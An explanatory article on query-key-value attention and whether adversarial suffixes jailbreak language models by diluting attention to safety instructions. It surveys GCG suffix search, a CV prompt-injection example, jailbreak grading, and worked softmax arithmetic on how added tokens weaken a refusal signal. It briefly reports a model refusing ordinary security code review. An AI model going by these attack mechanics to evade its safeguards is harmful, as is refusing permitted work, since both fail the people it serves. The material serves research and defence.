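# Query-key-value attention and whether crafted token sequences can override a language model's safety guardrails

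## What guardrails are and what the hijacking claim says

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. The companies that make these assistants add safeguards, called guardrails, meant to make them decline some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. It can be readable text, such as a role-play scenario, or a string of apparent gibberish that a search program has assembled.

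One explanation of why the gibberish works involves attention, the mechanism that compares vectors called queries and keys to set how much each part of a model's input influences each later part. On this explanation, the added string scores highest in the comparison and receives most of the attention, which leaves the harmful request with too little influence to trigger a refusal. Researchers call this attention hijacking.

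### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program called a tokenizer splits text into a sequence of tokens, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) defines a model's response as the tokens produced by repeatedly drawing one token from these probabilities, appending it to the sequence, and running the model on the longer sequence until the reply ends. The input at each step therefore includes the reply so far.

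A token sequence has no built-in speakers or turns, so a chat template marks them. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the template puts marker tokens around the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages and the assistant's earlier replies, and joins everything into one sequence. These template tokens differ between model families. The sequence ends with tokens that open the assistant's turn and cue the model to reply. These closing tokens come after everything the user wrote, and the model computes the first token of its reply at the last of them.

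Assistants that browse the web or run programs add more to the same sequence. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) lists system instructions, user queries, the dialogue so far, retrieved content and the model's own written-out reasoning as parts of a single stream. The markers are supposed to show rank as well as authorship: a system prompt outranks a user's message, and the model should treat text from a tool as information, not as instructions. The model follows this ranking only as far as training has taught it to respect the markers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, traces many security weaknesses in applications of these models to data and instructions sharing a channel, and compares the flaw to the one behind decades-old attacks on databases (NIST, 2025).

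### Three kinds of guardrail

In *Explained*, an article for the newspaper Business Standard, Kumari describes guardrails as the safety rules that developers set for a model. Developers build guardrails in three quite different ways.

Much of a model's caution comes from training. Pretraining teaches a model only to predict the next token of text, most of it from the web, and the model will continue a dangerous text as readily as a harmless one. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers that people have written. They also collect people's judgements of which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its scores as rewards, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. After this, the model refuses many harmful requests. It generates a refusal as a series of likely next tokens, without consulting a list of forbidden topics that a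 programmer could inspect, and the probability of a refusal depends on all the tokens before it.

Written instructions in the system prompt are a second safeguard, one that takes much less work because a developer can change them in a minute. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reproduces a prompt that researchers gave to Llama and Qwen models, which asks for a "helpful, respectful and honest assistant" and rules out harmful, unethical and illegal content. Such instructions are more tokens at the start of the sequence, and nothing outside the model enforces them, so they work only if the model follows them. The template of Google's Gemma model has no place for a system prompt, so the same researchers ran their Gemma conversations without one.

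Separate classifiers are programs outside the chat model, often language models themselves, that check the user's input, the assistant's output or both and block what they classify as harmful. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are an example. According to the company's description, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) on his weblog, the output classifier assesses the reply at each token and can halt it midway. Such a classifier can stop a reply even when the chat model has fully complied with the request. NIST warns that these classifiers can also be attacked, and that they may fail in the same cases as the model they monitor.

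According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies increasingly combine safety-trained models with input filters, output filters and other monitors, although attackers still succeed at a high rate. A claim that someone "broke the guardrails" of a model can therefore mean several things. In much laboratory work, it means that an open-weight model failed to refuse when run on a researcher's machine without such filters or monitors, and with a short system prompt or none.

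### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" as synonyms, which Willison (2024) complained about in a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing". maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his distinction. Jailbreaking attacks the safety measures built into a model. Prompt injection attacks an application, and by Willison's definition it must exploit the way the application joins text from an untrusted source to a prompt its developer wrote.

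In a jailbreak, the user wants something that the developer has trained the model to withhold, whereas in a prompt injection the user is often the victim. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it. The model may then act on the sentence as though the recruiter had written it, although the candidate never had access to the system. The exchange need not involve anything that safety training treats as harmful, since approving a CV is an ordinary task. The model has failed to rank the recruiter's instructions above the text of the CV. David C argues that this failure may never be completely fixable, because the model does not distinguish data from instructions internally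 and only predicts the next token.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections partly overlap. NIST classes a jailbreak as one kind of "direct prompting attack", in which the attacker is the main user, and reserves "indirect prompt injection" for attacks through documents, web pages and other resources that the model takes in. But it also describes a direct prompt injection, in which the main user's text overrides the system prompt, and a jailbreak can do this too. Ye and colleagues count a chat jailbreak as prompt injection only if the user's text impersonates a higher-ranking source. The difference matters for attention because a jailbreak has to overcome a learned tendency to refuse, while an injected instruction competes with another instruction, often about something innocuous.

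### Adversarial suffixes

An adversarial suffix is a token sequence, found by automated search, that an attacker adds to the end of an unchanged request to prevent refusal. Unlike the role-play stories and false pretexts that people write by hand, these suffixes usually make no sense to a reader, so researchers look inside the model for an explanation.

Automated search for these suffixes became widely known in July 2023 with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Zou and colleagues, whose method is usually called GCG. A suffix is universal to the extent that it works on many different requests, and transferable if it also works on models other than the one used in the search. The search usually needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and internal activity as well as its replies, which companies do not grant for their commercial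 models. However, an attacker could run the search on an open model and, if the suffix transfers, use it against a closed product.

### How researchers judge success

Most studies summarize an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the forbidden output. A person or a program has to judge whether each reply counts. The early method was to search the reply for set phrases. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) prints a list credited to Zou and colleagues, with entries such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "I do not", and counts a reply as a successful jailbreak if it contains none of them. This method takes almost no compute and always gives the same verdict for the same reply. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) applies a similar list of 30 phrases to about 215,000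 replies.

The alternative is to have a second language model read the request and the reply and grade them. If a reply gives full instructions and closes with "I do not recommend trying this", the phrase list counts it as a refusal because it contains "I do not", while a competent grader counts it as a jailbreak. The phrase list also counts a rambling or incoherent reply as a successful jailbreak if it contains none of the listed phrases. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) instructs its grading model to mark incoherent or evasive replies as failures, even when they contain no words of refusal.

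Some replies begin by agreeing and then refuse. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, saw this often enough to give it its own category, with the example "Sure, I'll help you. I cannot." Some phrase matchers check only the start of a reply and would count this as a jailbreak, but a matcher that searches the whole reply would not. Ben-Tov and colleagues used a classifier that grades each reply from 0 to 1. They counted scores of 0.65 and above as success, 0.35 and below as failure, and the rest as borderline.

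Graders also disagree with one another, partly because they define success differently. The GPT-4 grader in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* scores replies from 1 to 10 and counts only a 10 as a success. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, instead counted replies as successes even if human annotators had labelled them partially successful. A detailed but incomplete answer could be a success under one standard and a failure under the other.

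Mu compared six widely used evaluators with human labels, using the same judge model for the five that need one. On 400 replies that included refusals, the best was JADES, which splits a request into sub-questions and scores each. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time. JailbreakBench's evaluator, which asks a model for a single overall verdict, did markedly worse. The gap widened on a harder set of 330 replies that contained no outright refusals. Human annotators had labelled 73 of these replies as jailbreaks, so a program that always answered "failed" would have scored 78%. JailbreakBench's evaluator scored 85.5%, and more than a third of the replies it marked as jailbreaks were failures according to the human labels.

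Such false positives raise the measured attack success rate. An evaluator with a false positive rate of 5.8%, JADES's figure on the first set, would give an attack that never works a success rate of about 6%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) therefore chooses the judge with the lowest false positive rate, accepting that this may lower the measured success of every attack. Human labels are also an imperfect reference. Mu notes that the annotators of the 400 replies did not always agree, and that each of the two datasets came from a team that had also built one of the evaluators under test.

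The grading depends on which requests a model ought to refuse. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after learning of what it considered a jailbreak, and Anthropic responded by switching the model off for all customers. According to the security expert Katie Moussouris, whom Willison quotes, the model had refused to review some code for security issues and then complied when researchers asked it to fix the code. Anthropic called this a potential narrow jailbreak, but Moussouris said it was not a bypass, because defenders need such a model to find and fix flaws.

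A success rate also doesn't measure how much harm a successful jailbreak makes possible. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale rates each jailbreak from zero to three on capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools scores zero for capability gain, however reliably it works.

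### The claim in three strengths

Ben-Tov and colleagues traced the effect of GCG suffixes to information flowing from the suffix to the template tokens just before the reply. They argue that the suffix dominates the information the model takes in at those tokens and almost completely displaces the harmful request. People have since used "attention hijacking" for several claims that need different evidence.

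The weakest version of the hijacking claim, the attention claim, is that added tokens change where attention goes. Some version of this is bound to be true, because each position divides its attention among the tokens before it in shares that add up to one, and any new token takes a share. The attention claim is informative only if it means that adversarial suffixes take more than ordinary text of similar length would, at positions that matter for the reply. It also needs a definition of "more". A token can receive a large share of attention and pass on very little, so measuring shares and measuring what the tokens contribute may give different results for the same suffix.

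The stronger, causal claim is that the change in attention makes the model stop refusing. A correlation would not establish this, because the suffix might alter the model's internal state in some other way and shift attention only as a by-product, or it might push the model towards an agreeable opening that the rest of the reply then follows. To test the claim, researchers block or restore particular attention links inside the model, leave everything else in place, and observe whether the refusal returns. One of the judges described above still assesses each reply, so a weak judge can obscure the result of even a careful intervention.

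The deployment claim is that hijacking defeats the systems people actually use, with several guardrails in place. An attacker who cannot inspect a commercial model's weights would need a suffix that carries over from another model, or a search that uses only the model's replies. The suffix would also have to overcome the model's safety training and any protection its system prompt adds. If the operator runs an input classifier, the suffix must also get past a separate model with its own weights and attention. An output classifier can examine the finished text, so a harmful reply would have to get past it even if the suffix had hijacked attention inside the chat model.

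## How queries, keys and values set attention weights

The hijacking claim is about a calculation inside an attention head, a small unit that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Language models contain hundreds or thousands of heads, which all do the same arithmetic with different numbers. Working through one head by hand shows how a token can receive most of the attention and why this may have little effect.

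### The residual stream

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a machine translation design from which today's chat models descend. A transformer first uses a table to convert each token into a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result to that vector, so the final vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and the layers' results.

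*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, because a later layer can use an earlier layer's result only by reading it from there. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

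A typical layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part transforms the vector at each position separately, so only attention carries information between positions. Anything the last position contains about the user's request or the system prompt must therefore have arrived through attention heads, perhaps in several steps through intermediate positions. This makes attention a reasonable place to look for the cause when a model complies with a request it would normally refuse.

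### One head, step by step

Take one head and one position, and let x be the residual stream vector there. Most models first rescale x to keep its entries in a workable range, which engineers call layer normalisation. The head then multiplies x by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, and obtains three shorter vectors:

q = x W_Q (the query), k = x W_K (the key), v = x W_V (the value)

The head does this at every position, so each token has a query, key and value in each head. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys of the tokens up to that point, and the result determines how much of each token's value the position receives. In Vaswani and colleagues' translation model, the residual stream had 512 entries, and each query, key and value had 64.

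The comparison is a dot product: multiply the first entry of the query by the first entry of the key, the second by the second and so on, and add up the results. The total is large when both vectors are long and point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposite directions. The head divides it by the square root of d_k, the number of entries in a key, to get the attention score:

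score = q · k / √d_k

Vaswani and colleagues explain the division by assuming that the entries of q and k are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The dot product then has mean 0 and variance d_k, so vectors with more entries tend to give larger products. With 64 entries, a typical product is about 8 in size, and dividing by √64 brings it back to about 1. They suspected that without the division, large products would make training difficult because the gradients used to adjust the matrices would become extremely small.

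Next, the head applies a causal mask, which sets the score of every token after the current position to minus infinity. Without the mask, a model in training could base its prediction of a word on the word itself. The mask also makes the vectors at each position depend only on that token and the tokens before it, so a model can compute a token's keys once and keep them in memory while it writes its reply, as *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes.

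A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights. It raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

weight of token j = e^(score of j) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A masked token gets a weight of exactly zero, and every other token gets a positive weight, even if its score is negative. The ratio between two weights depends only on the difference between their scores. A score one point higher gives a weight 2.7 times as large, and a score five points higher gives one 148 times as large. Adding the same amount to every score for a query leaves the weights unchanged, so a score has meaning only relative to the other scores for that query. Elhage and colleagues note that scores for different queries are not comparable.

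Finally, the head multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the products. It multiplies the sum by a fourth matrix, the output projection W_O, which gives a vector with as many entries as the residual stream, and the layer adds this vector to x. Vaswani and colleagues write the calculation up to the output projection in one line, with the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V:

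Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

### A worked example

Suppose an attention head has keys with four entries, so √d_k = 2, and is working at the last position before the reply begins, where the query is (2, 2, 0, 0). This example compares the query with the keys of four earlier tokens: the first token of the sequence, a token from the safety instruction in the system prompt, a token from the user's request, and an ordinary word. A real head would compare it with the keys of every token in the conversation, including the one at the last position.

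The safety instruction has the key (2, 1, 0, 0). Its dot product with the query is 2×2 + 2×1 = 6, and dividing by 2 gives a score of 3. The same arithmetic gives the request a score of 2, the ordinary word 1 and the first token 0. The weights come from raising e to each score, which gives 20.09, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each result by their total, 31.19.

In the example, each value has two entries, which the output projection passes on unchanged, and the first entry counts towards refusing. The instruction and the request both have the value (1, 0), the ordinary word has (0, 1), and the first token has (0, 0).

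| Token | Key | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 3.2% | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Safety instruction | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | 64.4% | (1, 0) | (0.644, 0) |
| Request | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 23.7% | (1, 0) | (0.237, 0) |
| Ordinary word | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 8.7% | (0, 1) | (0, 0.087) |

The last column adds up to (0.88, 0.09), which the head writes to the residual stream. This vector pushes towards refusing with a strength of 0.88, nearly three quarters of which comes from the safety instruction.

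Dividing the scores by √d_k makes the weight less concentrated on the best match but doesn't change how the tokens rank. Without the division, the scores in this example would be 6, 4, 2 and 0, and the instruction would get 86.5% of the weight instead of 64.4%.

Real models have no single entry that stands for refusing, so Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, use a refusal direction, a direction in the residual stream whose strength tracks whether the model refuses. They convert this direction into each head's own smaller set of coordinates, then take its dot product with the head's output at the end of the user's instruction. A positive result means that the head pushes towards refusing. In the worked example, the direction is (1, 0) and the dot product is 0.88.

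### Many heads and many layers

An attention layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used eight in each layer, arguing that a single head would average together things that several heads can pick up separately. BERT-base, a widely studied language model from Google, has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, or 144 in all. In some models, groups of heads share one set of keys to save memory.

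Vaswani and colleagues join the heads' results into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as giving each head its own output matrix and adding up the outputs. The attention layer's output at one position is therefore a sum over heads and tokens. Each term is an attention weight times a projected value, which is the value multiplied by its head's output matrix, so a researcher can calculate exactly what one token contributed through one head.

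In every head, the attention weights for each query add up to 1, regardless of the length of the head's output vector. Averaging the weights across a layer's heads therefore counts a head that adds almost nothing to the layer's output as much as one that contributes most of it.

In the first layer, the query, key and value at a position come only from the token there. By the second layer, the residual stream also contains what the first layer's heads copied in, so keys and queries can reflect other tokens. Elhage and colleagues found that small models use this to form induction heads. If the current token has appeared before, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and makes that token more likely to come next. A single layer can't do this, because the key at a position has to contain information about the previous token, which an earlier head must copy there.

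This makes attention patterns in later layers harder to interpret. For example, a head in a middle layer might give most of its weight to the full stop at the end of the user's request. The full stop means little by itself, but by then its vector may contain much information about the sentence before it. A low weight on the words of the request would not prove that the request has lost its influence, since information from it may have reached the last position through the full stop.

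### Where to look and what to copy

A head's four matrices fall into two pairs. W_Q and W_K determine the scores and therefore which tokens the head draws on. W_V and W_O determine what it writes once it has settled on a token. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit, for query-key and output-value. With x_i for the vector at the current position and x_j for the vector at an earlier one, the two parts are:

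score = x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ / √d_k

what the head copies from j = x_j W_V W_O

The score depends on both positions, but the copied vector depends only on the earlier one. The current position therefore affects how much of that vector it receives, but not the vector's direction.

In models with a single attention layer, Elhage and colleagues found a head that had learned that "keep" earlier in a sentence makes "in mind" and "at bay" likely. Its QK circuit matched "in" and "at" with "keep", and its OV circuit raised the probability of both "mind" and "bay". Because the two circuits act separately, the head could not pair the words correctly, so it also raised the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They call such errors bugs, although learning these combinations probably helped the model overall.

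Most heads in these small models copied tokens, meaning that attending to a token made the model more likely to predict it next. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads seemed to do this, judging by a mathematical property of their OV circuits.

Because attention weights are computed separately from values, researchers can change one and leave the other alone. Elhage and colleagues describe running a model twice, recording the attention weights the first time and holding them fixed the second time. In a model made only of attention layers, ignoring layer normalisation, the output is then a linear function of the tokens, so each token's effect adds to the others'. An experiment that blocks attention between two chosen tokens relies on the same separation, since it removes a weight and leaves the matrices unchanged.

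Researchers can also use the OV circuit to trace a push towards refusal back through the model. For any matrix W, the dot product of Wx with a direction r equals the dot product of x with Wᵀr. So if W is a head's OV matrix and r is the refusal direction in its output, Wᵀr is the input direction that produces it. Yin and colleagues use this rule to trace the refusal direction from a middle layer back to the heads of earlier layers. Their tracing ignores layer normalisation and follows only the attention heads, so it approximates what the full model does.

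### Why a large weight can contribute little

A token's contribution through a head is its attention weight times its projected value, and a token can have a large weight but a small value. In the worked example, changing only the first token's key to (5, 0, 0, 0) raises its score from 0 to 5 and its weight from 3.2% to 83.1%. The token still contributes nothing because its value is (0, 0). The head's output is now (0.15, 0.02), all of it from the other tokens, which share the remaining 17% of the weight. The first token weakens the output only by taking weight from tokens with nonzero values, and added tokens can weaken a refusal in the same way.

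A token with a small weight can also have a large effect. With the original keys, the ordinary word has only 8.7% of the weight. If its value were (−5, 0) instead of (0, 1), it would contribute −0.44 and halve the head's push towards refusing. A chart of the weights would not show this change.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026), which studies a different kind of language model, derives the general rule. A sum of vectors can't be longer than the sum of their lengths, so the length of a head's output is at most the sum of each token's weight times the length of its value. If most of the weight goes to tokens with very short values, the output is short and the residual stream passes through the layer almost unchanged, so the head is in effect switched off.

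Trained models often give very large attention weights to tokens that carry little information. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines an attention sink by this mismatch. The sink is usually the first token of the sequence. In Llama and some other models, according to the survey, the first token frequently receives the largest weight in 98% of heads.

The distinction between weight and contribution goes back to *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020). They ran BERT on 992 pieces of Wikipedia text and recorded the weight and the length of the projected value for each token in each head. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT gives very large weights to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, and that changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's vector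 tended to be short where its weight was large (rank correlation −0.69), so the product stayed small. BERT also reduced the contribution of common words by giving them shorter vectors, while its attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency.

BERT processes text in both directions, unlike chat models, but later measurements on chat-type models gave similar results. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, measured values in five open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. The first token's value was typically between 5% and 30% as long as an ordinary token's in the same head. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports a similar pattern in several families of models that process images, where sink positions took 29% to 77% of the attention within an image but supplied only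 3% to 16% of the length of the head's output.

Length isn't the whole story, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how much each token adds in the direction of the final output:

share of output = weight × (length of projected value / length of output) × cosine of the angle between them

The shares add up to 100%, and a token whose value points against the output has a negative share. In the original worked example, the safety instruction has a share of 72.4%, the request 26.6%, the ordinary word 1.0% and the first token 0%. The ordinary word's share is much lower than its weight of 8.7% because its value is almost at right angles to the output.

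Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested how well attention weights approximate these shares in Llama-3.1-8B. For tokens after the first, the weight alone accounted for 45% of the variation in the shares, and the weight and angle together accounted for 83%. For the first token, the weight accounted for only 8%. They then ranked tokens by each measure in four models, set the values of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero, and measured how much worse the models predicted text. Tokens with large shares mattered more to the models' predictions than tokens with large attention weights. The main comparison left out sink tokens because deleting them harms a model far more than their meaning would suggest.

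Short values can still matter. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of the Llama model, the model's predictions got steadily worse. They found that the other tokens' values tend to point in slightly similar directions, while the first token's value points slightly away from them. They think a head gives small weights to many irrelevant tokens, whose contributions add up, and that the first token's contribution cancels part of the total. Mudarisov and colleagues found the same slight opposition in all five of their models.

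The worked example can show how both findings hold. If the first token again has a weight of 83.1% but its value is (−0.1, 0), a tenth as long as the others, it contributes −0.08. That is small next to the 0.88 that the head wrote originally but removes more than half of the 0.15 left over in that case, so a short value matters most when the head is writing little.

A chart of attention weights does not show how much an adversarial suffix contributes. Whether such contributions explain a model's behaviour is a separate dispute.

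### What training fixes and what the input controls

Elhage and colleagues distinguish a transformer's parameters from its activations. Parameters are the numbers learned during training, including the token table and the matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O in every head. They are the same for every user and conversation. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular input, including the residual stream, the queries, keys and values, and the attention weights. A jailbreak works only by changing the activations.

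A user can influence the keys only through the choice of tokens. Each token starts as a vector from the embedding table, which had about 50,000 entries in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied. In the first layer, a head can therefore produce only about 50,000 different keys, leaving position aside. In later layers, a token's key also depends on the tokens before it, and a sequence of just ten tokens from such a table has about 10^47 possibilities. Nearly all of these are text that no one would write, so neither ordinary training text nor safety training is likely to have covered how the model responds to them.

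The user also has some influence over the query at the last position, although the token there belongs to the chat template. In the first layer, that token's query is the same in every conversation, again leaving position aside. By the middle layers, earlier heads have copied information from the system prompt and the user's message into the residual stream at that position, and the query changes with it. In the worked example, the causal mask prevents a user who writes after the system prompt from changing the instruction's key (2, 1, 0, 0), but the user's text could change the query (2, 2, 0, 0) that the head compares with that key.

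### Position and the limits of a score

The calculation so far ignores word order. If a head compared only x_i and x_j, it would give a word the same score whether it came one token earlier or a thousand. Vaswani and colleagues solved this by adding a position vector to each token's starting vector. Most current models instead use rotary position embeddings, which *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* describes as the most common method for standard attention heads.

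The rotary method takes the entries of each query and key in pairs and rotates each pair, as a point on a plane, by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs rotate faster per position than others. When the head takes the dot product of a query and a key, the shared part of the rotation cancels, so position affects the result only through the difference between the two tokens' positions. *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) expresses the result for a query at position m and a key at position n as the dot product of the original query with the key rotated by n − m steps.

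In the worked example, suppose that the distance between the safety instruction and the last position rotates the first pair of entries by a quarter turn. The instruction's key changes from (2, 1) to (1, −2) in that pair, its dot product with the query falls from 6 to −2, and its score falls from 3 to −1. The head now gives the instruction less weight than the first token, even though its words are the same. Real heads have many pairs that rotate at different speeds, so the effect of distance is usually less abrupt.

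*Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes that rotating a vector changes its direction but not its length. The dot product of a query and a key therefore cannot exceed the product of their lengths, whatever the distance between their tokens. In the example, the instruction's score is 3 and cannot exceed 3.16.

A key's score depends on its length as well as its direction. The request's key, (1, 1, 0, 0), points in exactly the same direction as the query. The instruction's key points in a slightly different direction but scores higher because it is longer. A token could therefore receive a large weight by having a very long key that points only roughly in the query's direction.

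Some models prevent this with query-key normalisation, which rescales every query and key to a standard length before the dot product. In one common form, that length is √d_k, so the score is √d_k times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and cannot exceed √d_k. In the worked example, this caps every score at 2. The request now scores exactly 2 and gets 38.5% of the weight, the instruction scores 1.90 and gets 34.8%, the ordinary word scores 1.41 and gets 21.5%, and the first token scores 0 and gets 5.2%.

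Models without this step also have an upper limit on attention scores, because layer normalisation limits the length of x and a fixed matrix can stretch a vector only by a limited factor. But that limit differs from head to head and may be far above the scores that ordinary text produces.

Query-key normalisation caps the ratio between two tokens' attention weights, but the cap loosens as d_k grows. With d_k = 4, scores lie between −2 and 2, so the ratio can't exceed about 55. With d_k = 64, a more realistic size, they lie between −8 and 8, and the ratio can reach nearly nine million. Many models also multiply the rescaled vectors by learned factors, which can raise or lower the cap. Normalisation removes the advantage of a very long key, but a token whose key points in nearly the same direction as the query can still get almost all of the attention.

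## How added tokens take attention from other tokens

A head's attention weights add up to 1, so a token added to the input can get weight only if other tokens lose some. If the existing tokens keep their scores, softmax determines exactly how much they lose.

Take one query and let Z_old be the sum of e^(score) over the tokens already in the input. In the worked example, Z_old is 31.19. Let Z_new be the same sum over the added tokens. An old token's weight was e^(score) divided by Z_old. Its numerator stays the same, but its denominator grows to Z_old + Z_new, so:

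new weight = old weight × Z_old / (Z_old + Z_new)

Adding a token reduces every old token's weight by the same proportion. In the worked example, the safety instruction has 2.7 times the weight of the request, and added tokens don't change that ratio. An added token therefore can't take weight from only the instruction. It also can't raise any old token's weight, because e^(score) is positive even when the score is negative. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) uses this property as a step in a proof about softmax models.

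The table applies the formula to the head from the worked example. The last column gives the head's push towards refusing if the added tokens have a value of zero.

| Added tokens | Z_new | Old weights multiplied by | Instruction | Request | Added tokens | Push towards refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 64.4% | 23.7% | 0% | 0.88 |
| One with score 4 | 54.60 | 0.364 | 23.4% | 8.6% | 63.6% | 0.32 |
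| Five with score 0 | 5 | 0.862 | 55.5% | 20.4% | 13.8% | 0.76 |
| Twenty with score 1 | 54.37 | 0.365 | 23.5% | 8.6% | 63.5% | 0.32 |
| A thousand with score 0 | 1,000 | 0.030 | 1.9% | 0.7% | 97.0% | 0.03 |

Adding one token that scores a single point higher than the instruction cuts the instruction's weight by nearly two thirds, while adding five tokens that score 0 barely changes it. But adding twenty tokens that score no higher than the ordinary word reduces the weight as much as adding the single high-scoring token. The attention claim therefore needs a comparison with ordinary text of the same length.

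### Weakening a signal and reversing it

When the added token's value is zero, the head's output shrinks from (0.88, 0.09) to (0.32, 0.03), which is 36% as long and points in the same direction. However much attention the other tokens lose, the first number stays positive because the formula multiplies it by a positive factor.

To reverse the push, the added token has to contribute something of its own. If c is the first entry of its value, then:

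push towards refusing = (27.47 + 54.60 × c) / 85.79

Here 27.47 is the sum of e^(score) for the instruction and the request, the two tokens that push towards refusing, and 85.79 is Z_old + Z_new. With c = 0, the push is 0.32. With c = −1, the added token's value is (−1, 0) and the push is about −0.32, so the head now pushes against refusing as strongly as it pushed towards refusing at c = 0. The push is zero at about c = −0.5.

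These two effects change the refusal signal differently. If a suffix works only by taking attention, the signal should shrink towards zero but keep its sign. If the signal changes sign, the suffix tokens must be contributing an opposing vector, or something else in the model must have changed. Weakening the signal may still be enough for a jailbreak if the model refuses only when the signal reaching the later layers is above a certain strength.

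*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) notes that a layer's output does not necessarily change when its attention spreads over a longer sequence, partly because of layer normalisation. Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard length, so it would restore a head's shrunken output if the vector contained nothing else. But in a chat model, the residual stream also contains the output of every other head and layer, and rescaling the total does not restore one head's share.

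### Long inputs

The dilution in the row with a thousand added tokens happens in any long conversation or document, even without an attack. *LaPA²* (2025), a paper on controlling the style or content of long generated texts, defines attention dilution as the steady fall in the total weight of a fixed-length prefix as the sequence grows. If all scores come from the same distribution, the prefix's expected share of the weight equals its share of the tokens. A 50-token system prompt would then get half the weight in a sequence of 100 tokens and 1% in a sequence of 5,000.

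According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a token can keep its attention weight as the input gets longer only if its lead in score grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens. A token needs a score of 6.9 to hold half the weight when a thousand other tokens each score 0, and 13.8 when a million do.

Added tokens are a problem for models that cap their attention scores. If every score lies between −σ and σ, the largest possible weight for one token among N is e^(2σ) / (e^(2σ) + N − 1). Query-key normalisation in the worked head caps scores at 2, so no token could hold half the weight once it had more than 55 competitors. The cap prevents one crafted token from taking nearly all the weight, but it also prevents a safety instruction from keeping a high weight in a long input.

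Some designs change softmax to limit how much attention added tokens take from others. One method described in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) multiplies all scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the amount of text. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) studies α-entmax, a replacement for softmax that gives a weight of exactly zero to tokens whose scores are far enough below the highest ones. A thousand irrelevant tokens with such low scores would take no attention from the safety instruction, but an added token with a high score would still take some.

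### When the scores change

The formula is exact only if the queries and keys stay the same. In a real model, this is true at best in the first layer, and only if position is ignored. With rotary position embeddings, a 20-token suffix moves the last position 20 steps further from the system prompt and the request, which changes the angle between its query and their keys. This can raise or lower their scores even before the softmax turns scores into attention weights.

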